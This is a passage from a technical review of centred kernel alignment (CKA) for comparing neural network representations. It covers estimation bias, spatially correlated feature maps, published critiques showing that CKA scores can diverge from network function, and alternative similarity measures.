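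This result concerns a trend with scale and does not mean that all similarity between models comes from chance. In *The Shared Substrate of Modern Encoders*, Radwan (2026) applied the same calibration to 14 vision encoders on 13,394 images. The calibrated scores still showed a 7.4-fold separation between encoders trained to tell images apart and encoders trained to fill in missing pixels. With so many images, the chance level would be only 0.13 even for 2,048 independent features, so there was less inflation to remove.

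### When the features are also a sample

Debiased CKA corrects for a limited number of images, but it treats the features as complete. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that it underestimates similarity if the recorded features are a sample from a larger population, as in brain recordings. On average, it multiplies the true value by approximately

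1 / √((1 + (γ_X − 1)/p)(1 + (γ_Y − 1)/q))

where p and q are the numbers of recorded features, and γ is the effective dimension β of the whole population with unlimited inputs. The numerator of CKA compares features of one layer with features of the other, but each norm in the denominator also compares every feature with itself. These self-comparisons make the denominator too large.

Chun and colleagues demonstrate the problem using two populations with a true CKA of 1 and a dimension of 300. With 200 neurons sampled from each, the formula predicts a debiased score of only 0.40. Their estimator also skips comparisons of a neuron with itself, and it recovers a value close to 1 even from few neurons.

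For feature maps, the correction matters when a researcher keeps only a random subset of the columns to save memory. If two flattened maps each have an effective dimension of 500 and the researcher keeps 2,000 columns of each, debiased CKA comes out about 20% too low. If the matrices include every channel and position, comparing those two particular networks requires no correction.

The formula also suggests another explanation for the 2019 finding that wider networks become more alike. Suppose that networks of every width draw their neurons from the same population, with an effective dimension of 50. The expected score would be 0.25 for two networks with 16 neurons each, 0.57 for two with 64, and 0.91 for two with 512. This rise would come from drawing more neurons, not from any change in what the networks learn. It is an open question whether this explains the published trend, since real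 networks of different widths may well learn different features.

Xiong and colleagues show that whether a CKA score is too high or too low depends on what one regards as the sample. For two layers of 1,000 independent random features and 1,000 inputs, ordinary CKA is about 0.5. If the layers stay fixed and the number of inputs grows, the score falls to 0, because no feature of one layer correlates with any feature of the other. If the inputs stay fixed and the layers grow wider, the score rises to 1, because both Gram matrices approach the same multiple of the identity. The 0.5 therefore overestimates the score with unlimited inputs and underestimates the score with unlimited features.

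### Why no correction is perfect

CKA remains somewhat biased even when each HSIC estimate is unbiased, because it divides one estimate by the square root of the product of two others. Chun and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator has this bias, but they find it much smaller than the bias they remove.

Xiong and colleagues prove that no estimator can avoid the problem entirely. In their example, every neuron of the first system has the same response pattern A. Each neuron of the second system has pattern A with probability w and an uncorrelated pattern B otherwise. The true CKA is

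w / √(w² + (1 − w)²)

An experiment records N neurons of the second system, and only the number with pattern A gives information about w. That number follows a binomial distribution, so the expected value of any estimator is a polynomial in w of degree at most N. The true CKA is not a polynomial in w, so no estimator's expected value can equal it over any range of w.

Centred kernel distance avoids the division. With each Gram matrix divided by its number of features, its square is

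CKD² = HSIC(K, K) + HSIC(L, L) − 2 HSIC(K, L)

A sum of unbiased estimates is unbiased, so it is enough to estimate each term without comparing an input or a neuron with itself. Xiong and colleagues also show that, with M inputs and N_X and N_Y neurons, the variance of the estimate is at most a constant times CKD² · ε + ε², where ε = 1/M + 1/N_X + 1/N_Y. This bound does not depend on the complexity of the inputs, and increasing only the number of inputs or only the number of neurons eventually stops helping. Experiments with random networks, trained image classifiers and recordings from macaque monkeys fit the theory.

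However, the distance, like HSIC, depends on the scale of the activations. This is a serious drawback for comparing different layers of a network, because most of linear CKA's success in the layer-matching test came from normalisation. Xiong and colleagues don't recommend their distance as a general replacement for CKA, and they name normalisation as a problem for future work.

The theory also assumes that neurons are independent draws from a population. The columns of a flattened feature map are not independent, because one filter produces a channel's values at every position. The number of columns therefore overstates the number of independently sampled neurons.

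### The unsolved problem with positions as rows

All these corrections assume that the rows are independent samples, or at least that shuffling them doesn't change the distribution of the score when the layers are unrelated. This usually holds for separate photographs, but neighbouring positions in a feature map violate it.

For two maps with one channel each, linear CKA is their squared correlation. If the maps are unrelated and all 256 values on a 16 × 16 grid are independent, it averages 1/255, or 0.004. If both maps are constant within blocks of 4 × 4 positions, each has only 16 independent values, and the average rises to 1/15, or 0.07. Shuffling individual positions breaks up the blocks and gives a baseline of 0.004, so two unrelated smooth maps would often appear significantly similar against that baseline.

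Debiasing fails for a related reason. Suppose a researcher enlarges two unrelated maps with n positions each by copying every position m times. The Gram matrices then contain not only the inner product of each row with itself but also its inner products with its copies, which are exactly as large. Setting the diagonal to zero removes only one in m of these entries. For p independent channels, the chance level of debiased CKA becomes approximately

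p / (p + n · m/(m − 1))

For two 8 × 8 maps with 3,584 channels, debiased CKA averages 0 on their own grid. Copying both maps to 16 × 16, where m is 4, raises the average to about 0.98, almost the same as ordinary CKA. Copying only one map would not inflate the score if the rows of the other were independent. But in real feature maps, neighbouring positions resemble each other in both maps even without resizing, and bilinear enlarging adds more near-copies.

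Stacking the positions of many images lowers the chance level, but it is hard to know by how much. With 1,000 images, a 7 × 7 grid and 256 independent channels, the matrix has 49,000 rows and the formula gives a chance level of 0.005. If all 49 positions of an image held the same vector, the matrix would contain only 1,000 distinct samples and the level would be 0.20. The level for real maps is somewhere between these two values.

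For samples that come in groups, Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffling in a way that preserves the dependence, for example by exchanging whole groups. With stacked positions, this means reassigning complete feature maps to different images while leaving every position in its place. The maps stay smooth, which makes the baseline much more realistic. The baseline also retains similarity that depends on the grid itself, such as the effect of padding at the borders or of photographers tending to centre the subject. Calibration would then remove that similarity too, which is appropriate for testing whether two layers respond alike to the content of each image, but not if similar responses to the image border should count as real agreement.

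One could also extend the debiased estimator to delete every product between two positions of the same image, not just the diagonal. This would remove the near-copies, but also the relations within each image, which are often the reason for choosing this layout.

When the rows are the positions of a single image, there are no other groups to exchange. One option is to shift one map circularly across the grid, which largely preserves its smoothness. But a 16 × 16 grid has only 256 shifts, neighbouring shifts give almost the same map, and the wrap-around creates artificial edges. The baseline suggested earlier, which pairs each map with one from a different image, avoids these edges and provides as many comparisons as there are pairs of images. For the BAGEL comparison on a 16 × 16 grid, the useful result would be how far the scores for matching images exceed those for mismatched ones.

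## Whether a high CKA score means similar function

A score well above its chance level shows that two layers arrange the same inputs in similar ways. Many researchers also take a high score to mean that the layers perform the same function, and a low score to mean that they perform different ones. Critics have disputed both conclusions since 2021.

In this dispute, "function" can mean a network's outputs, the information that a simple decoder can extract from a layer, or the mechanism inside the network. Linear CKA has a proven link to the information a simple decoder can extract, averaged over random decoding tasks. Much of the criticism concerns tasks that this average represents badly.

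### Deleting most of a layer

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) judges similarity measures the way statisticians judge tests. A good measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) and ignore changes that don't (specificity).

They worked mainly with BERT, a language model with 768 neurons per layer in its standard version. To test specificity, they compared copies of BERT trained from different random seeds. Under PWCCA, the weighted version of CCA, layer 7 of one copy was further from layer 7 of a second copy than from any other layer of its own network. CKA did better, placing layer 7 of the first copy closer to layer 7 of the second than to layers 4 and 10 of its own network.

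One sensitivity test deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest. A deletion counted as detected once it changed the layer more than a change of seed did. The test also measured how well a linear classifier could still tell positive from negative sentences. Its accuracy was 80% before any deletion, and guessing would give 50%.

| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Classifier accuracy by then |
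|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

Orthogonal Procrustes is an older method that rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance.

The formula for CKA in terms of principal components explains the result. If one deletes some components of a layer and compares the rest with the original, the score is

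CKA = √(Σ λᵢ² over the kept components / Σ λᵢ² over all components)

Suppose the variances of the principal components are 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Keeping only the first component gives a CKA of 0.96, although 39% of the variance is gone. Deleting only the first component gives 0.28. *Geometric Stability* (2026) reports a simulation of the second case, in which CKA fell to 0.273 after the first component was deleted and to 0.043 after the first five were. Debiasing made little difference. So deleting components can barely change CKA or reduce it sharply, depending on whether those components have low or high variance.

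Ding and colleagues also ran broader tests, in which CKA did better. They took networks that differed in a known ability and checked whether a larger difference in ability went with a larger distance between layers. When the layers differed in depth and seed, CKA had the highest rank correlations on the two language tasks, 0.876 and 0.905. When they differed in deleted components, CKA had the lowest correlation, 0.751, compared with 0.860 for Procrustes and 0.870 for PWCCA.

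CKA also came last, at 0.462, on a set of 100 BERT copies that performed similarly on ordinary sentences but very differently on sentences designed to make shortcuts fail. On the hardest tests, no measure exceeded 0.25. For image classifiers, CKA and Procrustes had similar average correlations, at 0.307 and 0.303. These results show a specific weakness in CKA, but not that it is worse overall.

### Moving half of the points

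Deleting small components barely changes the CKA score, even when it harms a classifier. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) studied a change that greatly lowers the score without harming any classifier.

Take a centred layer X and make a copy. In the copy, leave a fraction ρ of the rows where they are, and move all the others a distance c in one direction. Davari and colleagues prove that, as c grows, linear CKA between the layer and its copy approaches

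ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖μ‖²/m · √β

Here μ is the mean of the rows that stayed, m is the mean squared length of all rows in X, and β is the effective dimension of X. When c is large, the copy's largest principal component indicates only whether an input moved. Its variance grows with c², so it dominates the CKA sum. The score then measures only how strongly the original layer separated the moved inputs from the rest.

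One experiment used 10,000 points from each of two neighbouring cubes in 1,000 dimensions and moved one cube away from the other. Distances within each cube stayed the same, but CKA between the original and shifted points soon dropped below 0.2. The formula gives a score of about 0.17 for a shift of 13, roughly the distance between two typical points in the same cube, and a limit of about 0.11 as the shift grows. CKA also dropped with an RBF kernel whose bandwidth was the median distance.

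This movement need not change a linear classifier's decisions. The classifier computes w · x for each class, where w is that class's weight vector. If the direction of movement v is perpendicular to every w, then w · (x + cv) = w · x, and all decisions stay the same. A ten-class classifier has only ten weight vectors, so in a layer of 64 neurons, at least 54 independent directions are perpendicular to all of them. Davari and colleagues moved the activations for one group of images in the last hidden layer of a small CIFAR-10 network, without crossing any class boundary. CKA between the original and moved versions fell almost to 0, although one linear classifier could still classify both with over 90% accuracy.

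Moving a single image's activation vector far enough has the same effect. With 10,000 images and an effective dimension of 10, the vector would have to move about 56 times the typical length of an activation vector before its component had as much weight in CKA as the rest of the layer.

They also altered the CKA heatmaps of trained networks directly. They continued training with two goals, to keep the original outputs and to make the heatmap match a chosen target:

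| Target for the heatmap | Accuracy with linear CKA | Accuracy with RBF CKA |
|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| High similarity between first and last layer | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| High similarity between all layers | 85.5% | 85.4% |
| Low similarity between all layers | 85.4% | 84.3% |

Other target heatmaps included pictures of a Christmas tree and a goblin, and matching them lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points. Wide ResNets could also be trained to produce a heatmap like that of a narrow one. Davari and colleagues plotted the last hidden layer of a manipulated network and found that training had moved some images of a single class far from the rest. This is the method used in the theorem, although the network was not explicitly trained to use it.

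The best defence of CKA is that these networks did change internally, and its scores reflected the change. But the experiments show that a network's behaviour can't be inferred from its CKA heatmap alone. Davari and colleagues say they don't mean to discredit CKA and that many applications may never involve such transformations. They urge the most caution when nobody knows or controls how a model was trained, as with many downloaded models.

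### Blue backgrounds and the block structure

Ordinary training can produce extreme points too. In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) studied the bright square they had earlier found in the heatmaps of large networks. In a 164-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, most images had small values along the first principal component of the layers in the square, but a few had values orders of magnitude larger. The images with the largest values had blue backgrounds in one training run and white backgrounds in another.

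When Nguyen and colleagues left out the 10% of test images with the largest values, the square vanished in all three runs they examined. In one run, leaving out 1% was enough. They also made plain images by filling each one with the top left pixel of a photograph. The network that responded strongly to blue backgrounds responded even more strongly to plain blue than to the original photographs, but only weakly to plain white. The other network did the opposite. This difference explains why the square varies so much between training runs.

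The layers in the square do share a component, but the square is easy to misread because that component mostly reflects how a minority of images differ from the rest. Nguyen and colleagues could also prevent the square, without reducing accuracy, by penalising any first component that held more than 20% of a layer's variance. Their other evidence that some of these layers are redundant doesn't depend on CKA.

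With positions as rows, a few tokens with very large activations could dominate the score in the same way.

### Similarity inherited from the input

A high CKA score may also come entirely from the input images, rather than from anything either network learned. Davari and colleagues compared a normally trained CIFAR-10 network with one trained to memorise random labels and one that was never trained. The networks' early layers had high CKA with one another, although their filters looked very different and were not equally useful to a linear classifier.

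Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, treat the similarity of the inputs as a confounder, a common cause that makes two things look related. Two nearly identical photographs will have similar activations in the first layers of almost any network. Their remedy is to compute a Gram matrix K₀ from the raw inputs and subtract as much of it as possible from each layer's Gram matrix K:

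dK = K − αK₀, where α = ⟨K, K₀⟩ / ⟨K₀, K₀⟩

This α is the ordinary regression coefficient, which minimises the residual. The residual can have negative eigenvalues, which no set of activation vectors could produce, so the method sets those to zero and rescales the rest before computing CKA as usual.

In their opening example, the first layers of two ResNets scrambled with random noise had a CKA of 0.99. A pretrained ResNet and its fine-tuned version had only 0.95. After the correction, the scores were 0.43 and 0.72, which is the order one would expect. The example used only 20 images, however, so some of the 0.99 may be the chance level for a layer with many features. Their larger tests gave mixed results:

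| Test | CKA | Corrected CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Share of related network pairs that stand out from random pairs | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Share of cases where less added noise gives clearly higher similarity, across 19 image corruptions | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Rank correlation with the similarity of image domains | 0.675 | 0.751 |
| Rank correlation with the similarity of languages | −0.231 | 0.717 |
| Rank correlation with differences in accuracy on corrupted images | 0.139 | 0.145 |

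The two domain tests compared a pretrained model with versions fine-tuned on other kinds of pictures or other languages. A model should change more when the new data differ more from the old. Uncorrected CKA showed the reverse for languages, because each score used a different set of sentences. The correction helped least in the last test, where every score used the same photographs.

Early layers seem the most affected. In the first row of the table, the correction made the biggest difference in the third and fourth of eight blocks, where corrected CKA identified every related pair and ordinary CKA identified none. Neither version identified any in the last four blocks.

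A short calculation shows why an untrained early layer already scores so high. If we ignore the nonlinearity, a convolution with many random k × k filters gives two images activations whose inner product at any position is close to a multiple of the inner product of their pixel patches. Flattening the feature map sums these inner products over all positions. Each pixel away from the border lies in k² patches, so the flattened Gram matrix is close to a multiple of K₀, the Gram matrix of the raw pixels. Two such layers therefore have a CKA near 1, even if their random weights differ.

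Pooling doesn't remove the problem, because averaging the patches first leaves little more than the mean colour of each image, and two untrained layers will still have a high CKA score based on that. To correct a pooled comparison, it would make sense to compute K₀ from pooled pixels too.

High resolution is less clearly the cause. In a ResNet, the grid shrinks as the layers get further from the input, so the experiment can't separate the effect of resolution from that of depth. The largest gain in the table came from a language model, which has no grid. Repeating the test on a vision transformer, whose grid stays the same size throughout, would show how much depth matters on its own.

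Cui and colleagues don't recommend the correction for every comparison. They expect corrected and uncorrected CKA to lead to similar conclusions when comparing networks with different seeds or architectures on a single dataset. In some neuroscience studies, the similarity of the stimuli is part of what researchers want to measure.

### Identical function, score near zero

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove that two networks can compute exactly the same function and still have a linear CKA close to 0. The construction starts with a layer of two units whose responses are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Network A has M copies of the first unit, each with the original outgoing weights divided by M, so the output is unchanged. Network B instead has M copies of the second unit, with its outgoing weights divided in the same way.

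Let q₁ and q₂ be the centred Gram matrices of the two original units. Network A now has the Gram matrix Mq₁ + q₂, and network B has q₁ + Mq₂. Their inner product is 2M and both have squared norm M² + 1 (in units where q₁ and q₂ have norm 1), so

CKA = 2M / (M² + 1)

This is 0.20 for ten copies and 0.02 for a hundred. The layers also contain the same information, since a linear map converts either one exactly into the other.

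Conversely, Yamins and Nayebi prove that a CKA score close enough to 1 guarantees that a rotated and rescaled copy of one layer fits the other well. The guarantee is weak at scores that people usually call high. For two layers of 64 units with an effective dimension of 10, a score of 0.99 guarantees only that the fit explains at least 49% of the variance, and 0.999 guarantees at least 84%. Real layers may fit much better than this worst case. But a score of 0.99 can go with a poor fit, as in the earlier example of two networks that shared one large component and none of their hundred small ones, where a linear map explains half of the variance.

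Duplicated units can give networks that share features a low CKA score. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) derives another cause, which applies to layers that encode more features than they have neurons. Suppose two networks each encode the same four uncorrelated features in two neurons. The first network represents features 1 and 2 as opposite directions of one neuron, and features 3 and 4 as opposite directions of the other. The second network pairs 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 in the same way. If the features are rarely active together, ReLU units can recover all four from either network, but linear CKA between the layers is 0.5.

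Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth show that symmetry in the stimuli can make a comparison misleading even without duplicates or packing. In their simplest case, the stimuli are directions on a circle, and four ReLU neurons prefer directions 90 degrees apart. If all four preferences are rotated by the same angle, a linear decoder still recovers the direction perfectly, but the similarity between the layer's responses to different stimuli changes. For four stimuli at right angles, CKA between a layer and a copy with its preferences rotated by 45 degrees is 0.82.

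They found the same effect in 1,000 small networks trained to compress and reconstruct a handwritten character at 180 rotations. The more two networks differed in this arbitrary angle, the lower their CKA (correlation −0.91), but the angle had no clear relation to reconstruction error (correlation 0.03). Having more neurons reduces the effect, but it returns when training leaves most of them inactive or redundant. The correction by Cui and colleagues can't remove it in general.

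It is still unclear how often any of this matters in large trained networks. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found that CKA also depends on rotation angle in three standard image models, including DINOv2, but they don't claim that the representations they compared were functionally equivalent. They add that this sensitivity may be useful to someone who wants to know how a code is arranged.

### The defence

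A defender of CKA can accept nearly all of these results. Kornblith and colleagues introduced linear CKA as resembling CCA with each direction weighted by its variance, so its dependence on high-variance directions is intended. Removing that weighting brings back CCA's problems, including its poor performance at matching layers. Many different geometries can also support the same output, so a measure that ignored every change that leaves the output intact could not describe a layer's geometry.

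Some evidence links similar geometry to similar behaviour in practice. Yamins and Nayebi cite a comparison by Bo and colleagues (2024) in which CKA and RSA tracked behaviour better than flexible linear regression did. Many of the networks in that comparison had random filters and performed poorly, however, and Yamins and Nayebi predict that regression would track behaviour better than CKA and RSA among networks that do their task well.

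The defence doesn't extend to claims about mechanism. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* cites experiments by Avitan and Golan (2025) in which researchers knew which model had generated the data. A different model often had the highest linear readout score.

### Alternatives

Orthogonal Procrustes is the most conservative replacement for CKA. It ignores the same rotations but gives large components less weight. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) proves that CKA depends on the square of a perturbed component's variance, whereas a measure closely related to the Procrustes distance depends on the variance itself. Harvey and Lipshutz show that the Procrustes distance also sets an upper limit on how much the best linear readouts of two layers can differ.

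*GULP* (Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) fits a linear decoder to each layer, with a penalty λ on large weights, and measures how much the two decoders' predictions differ. The paper defines the distance by the task of limited size on which the predictions differ most, but its formula sums the squared differences over a complete set of tasks. The result can overstate that largest difference but not understate it. Like canonical ridge, the distance moves from CCA at λ = 0 towards CKA at large λ, though without CKA's normalisation.

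The two networks with M duplicated units show how these choices differ. The ridge column uses the same decoders as GULP with λ = 0.01, but gives the cosine between their predictions so that all columns run from 0 to 1:

| Copies M | Linear CKA | Procrustes similarity | Ridge decoders | CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1 |
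| 100 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1 |

On 37 ImageNet models, Boix-Adserà and colleagues found that GULP predicted differences between penalised decoders better than CKA, CCA or PWCCA, provided it used the same λ as the decoders. This advantage is partly built into GULP's definition. A user still has to choose λ, and so decide how small a component can be and still count.

In *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025) propose MKA, which changes the entries of the Gram matrix. It compares each input only with its nearest neighbours and gives every row the same total, so no outlier can dominate. When they moved two clouds of points apart, as Davari and colleagues had done, MKA stayed high while CKA fell. The block structure also disappeared from the heatmap of a ResNet-50. However, MKA largely ignores how distant groups lie relative to one another, which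 researchers sometimes want to compare.

Model stitching, which Lenc and Vedaldi used in 2014, tests function most directly, because it measures how much accuracy a network loses when it runs on another network's features, passed through a trained stitching layer. Duplicated units would not reduce accuracy, because the stitching layer can undo the duplication. However, a large drop in accuracy may mean only that the stitching layer trained badly.

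### What could decide between them

Benchmarks on ordinary trained networks are more informative than further counterexamples, which one can construct for any measure. On ReSi, Klabunde and colleagues' benchmark, Islam and colleagues found that MKA had the best average rank for vision models. CKA clearly ranked best for language models, and several methods based on near neighbours tied for graphs. They used CKA with an RBF kernel as a stand-in for the linear version. A simpler variant of CKA restricted to near neighbours did about as well as MKA, and better in many cases.

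Researchers could find out how common the troublesome cases are by checking a large collection of public models. They would look for layers in which one component or a few images account for most of the variance, and for features that one network duplicates far more than another. If these cases are rare, the proofs matter mainly for models that someone has manipulated.

To test similarity measures on feature maps, the benchmarks also need tasks other than classification. The vision part of ReSi uses ImageNet classifiers, so it can't show which measure best predicts whether two layers are equally good at finding an object's outline. A fair test would take networks that classify equally well but differ at segmentation, and check which combination of measure, layout and grid size detects the difference.
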